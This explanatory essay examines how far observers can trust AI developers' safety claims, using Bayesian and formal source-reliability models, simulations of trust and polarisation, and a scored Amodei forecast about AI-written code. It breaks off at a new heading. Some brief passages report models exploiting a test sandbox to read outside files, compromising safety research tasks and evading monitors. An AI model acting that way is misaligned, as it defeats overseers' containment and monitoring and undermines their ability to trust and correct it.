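# How observers should weigh AI developers' safety claims given their forecasting track records

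## What are AI developers asking observers to believe?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous their systems are and how they handle the dangers. Outsiders can check few of these claims directly, so they have to decide whether to take the developer's word for the rest. How much they should trust a developer's word depends partly on its track record, meaning how its past statements compare with what turned out to be true.

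A claim Anthropic made in September 2026 shows the difficulty. On 1 September the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, to everyone. With each major model, a developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the threshold for automated AI research in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a system crosses a threshold. A model crosses this one if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. The worry is that very fast research, in AI or in weapons, could threaten international security.

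Anthropic gave two main grounds. First, its staff had used the model heavily in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Second, neither an index of benchmark scores nor the company's internal measures showed AI dramatically speeding up its research, by which it means a sustained doubling of the pace.

An outsider can repeat almost none of this. Anthropic quoted no examples from its staff's use of the model. It built the index from internal benchmark results and removed many of the internal measures from the public version of its latest risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release and thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR had ten working days of access, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and noted it had not set out to verify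 compliance with any threshold.

That autumn METR got much deeper access, but its readers could still check little. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many such details confidential, so they doubt that more publishing can solve the problem. Public material rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, report in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics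 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in an earlier Anthropic card, and that they found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

### Four kinds of statement

The claim about Mythos 5.1 is an assurance, meaning a statement that a system or the safeguards around it are safe enough now. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called its model GPT-6 Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor, meaning roughly that it acts more as its developers intend. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that strong safeguards against misuse allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. Each of these claims is true or false on the day the developer makes it, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Waiting is only a limited help, because a dangerous system can run for a long time before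 anything bad happens. The wording often makes assurances even harder to check. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated one form of hidden misbehaviour "very unlikely" and the expected harm from another "low", and no single event would refute claims of that sort.

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do later. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in the registration document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Observers can check a forecast over time only if it is testable, and "may imminently" gives neither a date nor a probability. Developers have made bolder forecasts than this one.

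A commitment is a promise about what the developer will do later. Shortly before releasing Astra, OpenAI promised to share more details of its safety, security and alignment testing in the system card at launch. Safety frameworks consist largely of commitments, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies that had such a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Like a forecast, a commitment concerns the future, but the developer has far more control over whether it comes true. Observers can easily check whether OpenAI published the card at launch, but it is harder to judge whether the card gave "more details", because OpenAI did not specify a baseline for comparison.

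The fourth kind is a report of a past event. Anthropic disclosed in the September card that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model during a test, and read files outside it. Somebody already knows what happened, so the observer has to judge whether the account is accurate and complete. Anthropic also rated the incident "low severity". That rating is a judgement, closer to an assurance than to a report, and an observer may accept that the event happened and still doubt the rating.

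### How a statement turns out wrong

Bad luck explains some errors, especially in forecasts. Someone who gives each of ten events an 80% chance should expect about two not to happen, so a single miss proves little. A hedged assurance can also fail through bad luck, because something "very unlikely" will occasionally happen even if the developer judged the odds perfectly.

Developers' safety claims can also rest on poor measurement. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on their use of AI models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and METR's own earlier finding that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.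 Errors of this kind can make risk look higher or lower than it is. In a separate survey on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects that the staff overestimated.

Some limits on measurement remain no matter how carefully a company works. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare testing a language model to testing software, where the number of possible paths through even a simple program grows exponentially and nobody can try them all. Testers have to infer overall reliability from a sample, which requires them to make assumptions about how the untested errors are distributed. A developer can therefore run every test it knows of, report the results accurately and still give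 a false assurance.

Poor skill means drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence one has. METR also made this kind of complaint about the February report, saying that the overall argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

Developers also change their minds. A company can mean a promise when it makes it and drop it when circumstances change. Assurances change too, sometimes to correct a mistake and sometimes because the developer's assessment has changed. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, which had mistakenly given alignment risk as "low" where the body gave "very low". In the September card, Anthropic deliberately changed the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. It had also updated the threshold for automated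 research since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing its assurances over time needs to check that they refer to the same threshold.

Finally, any of the four kinds of statement can be deceptive. A speaker can say something they know to be false, or mislead with true statements. British government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published the finding, but Simula objected that the company had placed it "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula did not call this a lie, and nothing it describes amounts to one, but a reader who stopped at the headline would have been misled.

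### Competence and honesty

A source's reliability is how closely its reports match the truth. It depends on both competence, which is the ability to find out what is true, and honesty, which is the willingness to report what it has found. Bad measurement and bad reasoning are failures of competence, deception is a failure of honesty, and bad luck is neither. Broken commitments are hard to classify because outsiders can't easily distinguish a change of priorities from a promise the company never meant to keep.

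The August risk report shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with passages from the private one that METR had read. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate slightly under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. The public sentence matches the central estimate but omits the uncertainty about the number that matters for the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, the September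 assurance about Mythos 5.1 was probably false when Anthropic gave it.

Commentators have drawn different conclusions from this. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, disagrees with Anthropic about the evidence and reads the published findings as showing that the company has crossed the threshold. In the November card for the successor model, Anthropic again declined to declare the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses that card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and accuses the company of dishonesty, writing that readers "are being gaslit". Yet Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons from the same card and, tentatively, its judgement that the risk from misalignment remains low. Trusting a company on one subject but not another is coherent if there is some reason to think its reliability differs between them.

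### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives an exact account of how much a report should move an observer. Let $T$ be the proposition that a developer's claim is true, and $R$ the event that the developer makes the claim. The observer's prior is the probability they give $T$ before hearing the report, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

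$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(\neg T \mid R)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \neg T)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false. All of the observer's judgments about the developer's reliability are part of this ratio.

Suppose a legislator thinks it 80% likely that a new model is below some danger threshold, which gives prior odds of 4 to 1. She believes the developer would give an assurance 90% of the time if the model were below the threshold and 30% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the assurance raises the odds to 12 to 1 and her probability to about 92%. A more suspicious colleague has the same prior and accepts the 90% figure, but thinks the developer would give the assurance 75% of the time even if the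 model were above the threshold. His likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, so his probability rises only to about 83%.

The 30% could come about in two ways. The developer's tests might miss three dangerous models in ten while the company publishes everything it finds, or the tests might miss nothing while the company hides three bad results in ten. The assurance is equally strong evidence in both cases, so the legislator cannot tell from it whether the tests are weak or the company is hiding results. She would want to know, because better tests would fix only the first problem.

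The absence of an assurance is also evidence. If the legislator expected an assurance and none came, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.7, and her 80% would fall to about 36%. If a company called every model safe, its assurances would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and carry no information, so it matters that developers sometimes decline to give them. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out misuse for biological weapons.

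The same arithmetic applies to the evidence behind an assurance. When OpenAI called Astra better aligned, it reported that the model had drawn roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A better-behaved model would draw fewer flags, but so would a model that is better at avoiding them, and OpenAI reported in the same overview that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had told Astra to try, so the drop in flags is still evidence of better alignment, but weaker evidence than the halving suggests.

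In practice, the legislator has to estimate the 90% and 30% herself, and formal models of unknown reliability treat the source's trustworthiness as another uncertain quantity. A track record bears on those estimates, and it raises two questions. The first is how far a developer's past errors should discount its current assurances. The second is whether a record on one topic carries over to another, so that a company that misjudged when AI would reach some ability deserves less belief when it calls a model safe. The Mythos 5.1 assurance is a mixed case because it is a safety claim that rests almost entirely on a judgement of capability.

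### Who has to decide

Brundage and colleagues name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as the people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. These groups need different degrees of certainty. It makes sense to rely on an assurance when the odds that it is true exceed the ratio of the potential loss if it is false to the potential gain if it is true. At odds of 12 to 1, or about 92%, a customer choosing a coding assistant can go ahead if the loss from a mistake would be five times what the tool is worth. A legislator deciding whether to leave a danger unregulated, where the loss from a mistake might be a hundred times the benefit, would need odds above 100 to 1, or about 99%.

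For investors, an accurate probability that an assurance is true matters more than a threshold for believing it, since a price can reflect any probability. Journalists need fairly little evidence to attribute an assurance to the company, but much more to state it as fact. Members of the public are in the weakest position. They bear the risk if an assurance is false, but most have no decision to make that depends on it, so in practice they rely on the other groups' judgment.

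## How do formal models turn a source's report into a degree of belief?

The legislator herself estimated a 90% chance of an assurance if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is dangerous. Philosophers and psychologists who study testimony (statements meant to give others a reason to believe their content) have built formal models that derive such probabilities from an observer's trust in the source. The models also show how the observer should revise that trust after hearing the report.

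### A truthful source or a random one

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) describes one of the simplest of these models. It was written with scientific instruments in mind, but the model works for any source of reports. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or a randomising source, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The observer does not know which kind it is.

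The model needs three numbers. Let $h$ be the observer's prior probability that the claim is true, for instance that a new AI system is safe. Let $r$ be the observer's trust, meaning the probability they give to the source being reliable. Let $a$ be the probability that an unreliable source would say "safe" anyway. If the system is safe, the observer can hear "safe" from a reliable developer, with probability $r$, or from an unreliable one that happens to say it, with probability $(1-r)a$. If the system is dangerous, only an unreliable developer would say "safe". So, writing $T$ for the claim and $R$ for the report as before:

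$$P(R \mid T) = r + (1-r)a, \qquad P(R \mid \neg T) = (1-r)a$$

Putting these into Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(T \mid R) = \frac{h\,(r + (1-r)a)}{h\,(r + (1-r)a) + (1-h)(1-r)a}$$

An observer who is undecided about both the system and the developer has $h = r = 0.5$. If an unreliable developer would say "safe" half the time ($a = 0.5$), the chance of hearing "safe" is 0.75 if the system is safe and 0.25 if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the observer's belief that the system is safe rises from 50% to 75%. If an unreliable developer would always say "safe" ($a = 1$), perhaps for commercial reasons, those chances become 1 and 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the observer's belief rises only to 67%.

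The report also bears on trust. A reliable developer says "safe" exactly when the system is safe, so it says so with probability $h$, while an unreliable one says so with probability $a$. Bayes' rule then gives:

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid R) = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

In the example, trust stays at 50% if $a = 0.5$ and drops to 33% if $a = 1$. In general, trust rises when $h$ is greater than $a$ and falls when $h$ is smaller. A developer that would say "safe" regardless of the facts can therefore never earn trust by saying it. But if $a = 1$, an unreliable developer never reports danger, so an observer who hears such a report can be certain that the developer is reliable and the system is dangerous.

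The legislator's 90% and 30% correspond to $r = 0.6$ and $a = 0.75$. Her suspicious colleague's 90% and 75% correspond to a trust of $r = 0.15$ and an $a$ of about 0.88. Both began 80% sure that the system was safe, which is above her $a$ and below his. The assurance makes both of them more confident in the system, but it raises her trust in the developer from 60% to 62% and lowers his from 15% to 14%.

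Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare the main models in this field in *Formal models of source reliability*. They defend the assumption of a randomising source as a minimal picture of what an observer knows. No company chooses its safety statements at random, but an observer who has no idea how an unreliable source arrives at its statements can do little better than treat them as unconnected with the truth. Intermediate values of $r$ also let the model indirectly represent a source that is right most of the time.

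Developers often report a test result rather than simply asserting that a system is safe. Bovens and Hartmann model this by treating the report as evidence of the test result, and the test result as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe system would pass a test 75% of the time and a dangerous one 25% of the time. With $h = r = a = 0.5$, a report that the system passed raises the observer's belief that it is safe to 62.5%, compared with 75% for a direct and equally trusted report that it is safe. The figure is lower because the observer must allow for a wrong test result as well as a false report.

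The basic model also assumes that a source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. This is doubtful for AI developers, since a careless company may both build more dangerous systems and report on them less accurately. Bovens and Hartmann show that such a link can make a report weaker or stronger evidence. Suppose a developer is 80% likely to be reliable if its system is safe and only 20% likely if it is dangerous. Overall trust is still 50%, but with $a = 0.5$ an assurance now raises belief to 69% instead of 75%, because most dangerous systems come from unreliable developers, whose assurances carry no information about safety. If the claim seemed very unlikely to begin with, the link makes the report stronger evidence instead.

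### Several reports

If the developer says "safe" twice about the same system, the observer should return to the original $h$ and $r$ and calculate the probability of both reports together. A reliable source always repeats its report, while a randomising one says "safe" twice with probability $a^2$. If $h$, $r$ and $a$ are all 0.5, belief that the system is safe rises to 83% and trust in the source rises to 67%. If $a = 1$ instead, the second report leaves belief at 67% and trust at 33%.

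Merdes and colleagues explain why an observer goes wrong by updating after each report and using the new belief and the new trust as the next starting point, although most people would find this more natural. The first report links the two quantities, because if the source is reliable, the system must be safe. An observer who carries forward two separate numbers loses that link and misjudges the next report. With $a = 1$, the observer's belief rises from 67% to 75% and then to 80% as the developer repeats itself. After ten identical assurances, belief has reached 92% and trust in the developer has fallen to 8%, even though the belief rests entirely on the developer's word.

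Updating one by one also makes the final belief depend on the order in which the reports arrive, which is hard to defend as rational. But Merdes and colleagues think that people can hardly avoid updating this way, because nobody knows in advance what a source will say, and few could remember every past report and recalculate from the start. They also object that when the observer updates on everything at once, the starting trust goes into every calculation and the revised trust never affects the belief. In the example with $a = 1$, no number of assurances would move the observer from 67%, and that figure comes directly from an initial guess that the developer was 50% likely to be reliable.

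Contradictory reports expose another weakness. If a source says "safe", then "dangerous", then "safe" about an unchanged system, an observer who updates on all three reports at once must conclude that the source reports at random and return to their prior belief. This conclusion is too harsh on a developer that changed its mind because it ran a better test.

A matching report from a second source usually raises belief more than a repeat from the first. With all three numbers at 0.5, matching assurances from two independent sources raise belief to 90%. If $a$ is 1 instead, they raise it to 80%, while a repeat from the first source adds nothing. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions where two matching reports from one source raise belief more than one report from each of two sources, because consistency makes the single source look less random. These exceptions arise only when an unreliable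 source would say "safe" less than half the time.

*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) tested whether people reason this way about several sources. The Bovens–Hartmann model implies that trust in a source should drop when it reports something unlikely and recover when other sources agree. With a prior of 30% and $r = a = 0.5$, trust in the first source falls to 38% after its own report, then rises to 53% and 61% as a second and third independent source report the same thing. Participants' trust followed this U-shape. It fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same poor school. The same caution applies to an outside evaluator that relies on the developer's information, as METR mainly did when it tested Mythos 5.1.

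An additional favourable report from the same source can even lower belief that a system is safe. For example, a developer might report results from two hard tests, each of which a safe system would pass 30% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. The observer starts with a 50% belief that the system is safe, gives the developer a 30% chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable developer would report a pass 90% of the time. The first reported pass raises belief to 52%, but the second lowers it to 51%, because two passes on such hard tests make it more likely that the developer reports passes regardless of the results.

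Repeating a test is useful only if its errors are independent. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann 2005) surveys several models, including one of a source that always says "yes" when a claim is true and answers at random when it is false. Computer scientists use procedures like this to check whether a number is prime. The best-known one wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so three passes in a row are at least 64 times as likely for a prime as for a non-prime. A safety test that passes every safe system and a quarter of the dangerous ones would be equally powerful if its errors were independent from one run to the next. But if the test cannot detect a particular kind of danger, the same dangerous systems will pass every time.

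### Sources that mislead systematically

The Bovens–Hartmann model allows for useless sources, but not for sources that are wrong more often than chance. The philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere developed a model that allows for both. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) defines a source's reliability $x$ as the probability that it reports the truth when it says anything at all. A source with $x = 1$ is always right, one with $x = 0.5$ is no better than a coin flip, and one with $x = 0$ always says the opposite of the truth. The observer does not know $x$, so the model represents their trust as a probability distribution $\tau(x)$ over its possible values, with mean $m$.

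If the observer's current belief in the claim is $b$, a report that it is true changes belief and trust as follows:

$$P(T \mid R) = \frac{mb}{mb + (1-m)(1-b)}, \qquad \tau'(x) = \tau(x)\,\frac{xb + (1-x)(1-b)}{mb + (1-m)(1-b)}$$

The first formula is Bayes' rule with the average reliability $m$ in place of the unknown $x$. The report raises belief if $m$ is above 0.5, leaves it unchanged if $m$ is 0.5, and lowers it if $m$ is below 0.5. The second formula gives more weight to high reliabilities when the observer expected the message ($b$ above 0.5), and to low ones when they did not. An undecided observer with $m = 2/3$ who hears "safe" would raise their belief from 50% to 67%, and their trust in the source would not change.

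With this model, an observer can learn that a source is fairly good or that it misleads, whereas the Bovens–Hartmann observer can only judge whether it is perfect or random. But the model assumes that a source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. This assumption fits AI developers poorly, because a company's tests may clear nearly every safe system and still miss many dangerous ones. The parameter $a$ in the Bovens–Hartmann model can represent a bias towards reporting "safe", but Olsson's basic model has no equivalent. Vallinder and Olsson also suggest that their model fits strangers talking online better than sources with a long track record, because it ignores how much evidence supports the observer's trust.

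### Two ways to judge a source

All these calculations start from some level of trust, which can be estimated by comparing a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. This is called outcome-based estimation. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a new pregnancy test. The manufacturer tries it on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts how often the test was right for those who were and for those who weren't. From those counts it can directly estimate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

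Bovens and Hartmann describe the same procedure for an unproven method of dating ancient objects, testing it first on objects with the date carved into them. Suppose that, in their model, an observer with $r = a = 0.5$ checks a source on two systems already known to be safe, and the source correctly calls both safe. The observer's trust in the source rises to 80%. If the observer is undecided about the next system, the source's assurance then raises their belief that it is safe to 90%, compared with 75% without the check. With $a = 1$, the observer would learn nothing from the two correct answers, because an unreliable source would have given them too, so a useful record has to include cases in which "safe" was the wrong answer.

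Outcome-based estimation works only if observers can learn the outcomes of enough similar cases. Hahn and colleagues point out that many important questions concern a single event, such as whether a particular person committed a murder. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) adds that the method treats outcomes as certain, which they seldom are. A birth settles whether a pregnancy test was right, but a year without an accident is only weak evidence that an assurance about an AI system was true. Observers can also check one source against another, but Bovens and Hartmann show that if two sources of doubtful reliability agree on several implausible claims, an observer may have to trust both less.

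When an observer has no outcomes to check a source's reports against, they can use expectation-based updating, which means judging the source by whether its reports fit what the observer already believes. The Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models both work this way. For example, someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat will become slightly more confident that it is flat and trust the stranger much less. The observer is using an uncertain belief to grade the source and then using that grade to adjust the same belief, even though the result seems reasonable in this example.

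### What the simulations found

Merdes and colleagues tested by simulation whether expectation-based updating leads to the truth. In each run, one source reported ten times on a single claim, which was either true or false. The researchers varied the source's real reliability from 0 to 1 and the share of runs in which the claim was true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Some simulated agents revised their trust by Olsson's rules and some by a one-by-one version of the Bovens–Hartmann rules. All of them started undecided about the claim, with an average trust of 2/3. A third group kept its trust fixed at about that level.

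The agents that revised their trust did little better than those with fixed trust. In earlier simulations (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018, *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*), Olsson's trust-revising agents were even slightly less accurate than fixed-trust agents when the source was better than chance. These results are discouraging because revising trust takes effort and seems sensible.

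Olsson's model can represent a systematic liar, but none of the agents learned to detect one, because they had no way to tell it from a reliable source. A source that is wrong 90% of the time about a true claim produces the same reports, on average, as a source that is right 90% of the time about a false claim. An agent that begins by mildly trusting the source will therefore come to believe the lie, and will trust the liar more because its reports are so consistent. Starting from neutral trust doesn't help, because an agent in Olsson's model with an average trust of exactly 0.5 learns nothing about the claim from any report.

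The agents judged sources more accurately when the researchers told them the base rate, meaning how often claims of that kind were true. An agent that knows 95% of such claims are true has some independent reason to suspect a source that keeps denying them. At very high or very low base rates, the trust of Olsson's agents came close to the source's real reliability, but large errors about liars remained in many other settings. Agents that knew an extreme base rate also gave the reports so little weight that, with a good source, they sometimes did worse than agents that did not know it. In any case, nobody has a reliable base rate for how often a new frontier AI system is dangerous.

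Giving agents more time helped only partly. Von Sydow and colleagues ran networks of 50 agents for 50 steps, in which the agents received evidence and told each other what they believed. Agents that revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, but agents with fixed trust caught up, and overtook them when the evidence was only 66% reliable. When the evidence was usually wrong, both kinds drifted towards the false answer.

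These are simple worlds with a single yes-or-no question, and an observer of AI developers has other information to draw on. But the failure to spot liars follows from the logic of the problem, so better programming would not fix it. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of source reliability without a record of comparable past predictions to check. The plausibility of a company's statements is therefore a poor guide to its honesty. Observers need cases in which the company made a definite claim and someone later found out whether it was true.

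### How believers and sceptics drift apart

People do use expectation-based updating. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to rate people's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim by each person. For example, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by about half a point in both the first experiment and a repeat with new participants. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the first experiment but only 0.2 in the repeat, too little to show whether there was any effect.

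A separate test included no questions about reliability. Participants read one claim by a speaker, then rated how convincing they found a second claim by the same speaker on a different, neutral topic. They rated the second claim about 0.6 points higher if the first had been expected. So people carry trust from one statement to the next without prompting, even when they don't know whether the first was true.

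Collins and colleagues also found signs that people treat a claim from some sources as evidence that it is false. Hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker lowered belief in it by 0.7 points in the first experiment and 1.7 in the repeat. Olsson's model allows for this, unlike the basic Bovens–Hartmann model. Participants knew the speakers only as crude stereotypes, so the effects may not be the same size for well-known companies.

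The same habit can lead two people to draw opposite conclusions from one announcement. When Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for automated research, a reader who already agreed had a reason to trust the company more and one who already disagreed had a reason to trust it less, even though neither had learned anything new about whether the claim was true.

Olsson's formulas show how large this effect can be. Suppose a believer is 80% sure that a system is safe, a sceptic is 5% sure, and both start with the simulations' average trust of 2/3. The developer then says three times that the system is safe, and both update each time.

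| Assurances heard | Believer: system is safe | Believer: average trust | Sceptic: system is safe | Sceptic: average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.67 | 5% | 0.67 |
| One | 89% | 0.72 | 9.5% | 0.52 |
| Two | 95% | 0.77 | 10.4% | 0.43 |
| Three | 99% | 0.81 | 8.1% | 0.37 |

At first the sceptic moves towards the claim, but gives each assurance less weight than the last. By the third, their average trust has fallen below 0.5, so they take "safe" as evidence of danger. Both people followed the same rules and heard the same words. The reversal happens because the sceptic updates after each assurance. If they weighed all three together, starting from their original trust, their belief in the claim would rise to 17%.

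Vallinder and Olsson describe a related problem they call a "spiral of distrust". An observer who gets a few misleading reports early on may decide that a good source is unreliable, and then count its later, accurate reports against it. They found that overconfidence in one's own investigations can protect against this. In their simulations, overconfidence in other people seldom helped, and the best results came when average trust in others was between 0.5 and 0.6, barely above neutral.

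In their 2024 work on social networks, Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents. They called a group polarised if it ended with at least one agent more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Isolated agents never polarised when their trust was fixed, but sometimes did when they revised it, even though accuracy was their only goal. Letting agents communicate increased polarisation, especially among those revising their trust, and more so in larger groups. Revising trust barely improved accuracy. Disagreement about AI developers may therefore persist even among people with no stake in the outcome, and disagreement alone is not a sign that one side is arguing in bad faith.

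### Newer models

Later work has addressed some of these faults. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) formally describes how belief and trust can reinforce each other as learners update, until they find credible only those views of their sources that support the evidence they already accept. This account describes the problem more exactly, but learners in this position still need something external to get out of it.

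In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), each agent keeps count of the honest statements and lies it attributes to every other agent. If a message seems completely untrustworthy, the listener adds one to the speaker's count of lies and leaves its own belief about the topic unchanged. This removes one cause of polarisation, because the listener does not treat the message as evidence for the opposite. Speakers sometimes "blush" when they lie, which reveals the lie. Like a checked outcome, a blush is evidence that does not depend on the listener's prior opinion. Without a blush, the listener decides whether a message is a lie partly by how implausible it sounds.

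The most recent of these models, in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), concerns a listener who hears a result and a description of how informative it is. The listener blends that description with their own alternative, giving it more weight the more they trust it. Suppose a developer says that its evaluation clears 95% of safe systems and only 5% of dangerous ones. If an undecided observer accepts this description, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises their confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 95%. Suppose instead that the observer gives the description a weight of 0.6 and otherwise suspects that the evaluation clears 90% of systems of either kind. They would then expect a clean result from 93% of safe systems and 39% of dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.4 and their confidence rises only to 70%.

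This generalises the Bovens–Hartmann model, which blends a perfect source with a random one in the same way. It suits developers well, because system cards describe the tests as well as the results, and an observer can doubt the description without dismissing it. But the blending formula takes the weight of 0.6 as an input and cannot show whether a developer deserves it. To judge that, the observer needs a record of statements to compare with known outcomes. AI developers' capability forecasts are a good place to start, because some had dates that have now passed.

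## How accurate have developers' predictions about AI capabilities been?

Developers have made many predictions about AI, but few that anyone can score. Scoring a forecast requires a definite event, a deadline, some idea of how confident the speaker was, and a way to decide whether the event happened. Among the forecasts whose deadlines have passed, the best known were too optimistic about timing, while a few lesser-known ones were too cautious.

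### Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published the transcript in its *CEO Speaker Series*. He said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", meaning between June and September 2025. He added that within twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still decide what the software should do. He didn't say whose code he meant.

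In September Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

That October, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, assessed the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He read it charitably as a forecast about Anthropic alone, and counted only code that staff had merged into a shared codebase. On that measure, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting all useful code, including single-use scripts, would bring AI's share closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt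 relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't easily check his estimates either.

The share of code written by AI kept rising. In late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said it was "pretty much 100%" across the company, but a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). Amodei was therefore right about the direction, but more than four months after his deadline, 90% was still the top of Anthropic's official range.

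If Amodei meant the whole software industry, he missed by much more. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fore (2025) reports in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with Amodei's forecast the same week and predicted "more like 20-30%". Krishna didn't say whose code he meant either, and gave no deadline. His prediction was much closer than Amodei's for the industry but much further off for Anthropic.

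Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count. Amodei gave no probability, but "three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. That leaves 35% for what actually happened. One way to compare two forecasters is to take the likelihood ratio between them and measure it in doublings, or bits:

$$\text{B's lead over A} = \log_2 \frac{P_B(\text{what happened})}{P_A(\text{what happened})}$$

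Taking Amodei's own probability of missing his deadline as 35%, a sceptic who put it at 70% would outscore him by $\log_2(0.70/0.35) = 1$ bit for a miss. Greenblatt, who had expected a miss, estimated that he would have won a little over one bit. Even a sceptic certain of the miss would have won only 1.5 bits, so the penalty is modest, though this doesn't settle how much to lower trust in Amodei's next forecast.

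Greenblatt was more bothered that Amodei had called the prediction true and never clearly corrected himself. This bears on Amodei's honesty, because he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his own forecast look right. But Greenblatt thought a careful reader of the whole exchange with Benioff could get nearly the right idea.

### OpenAI's research intern

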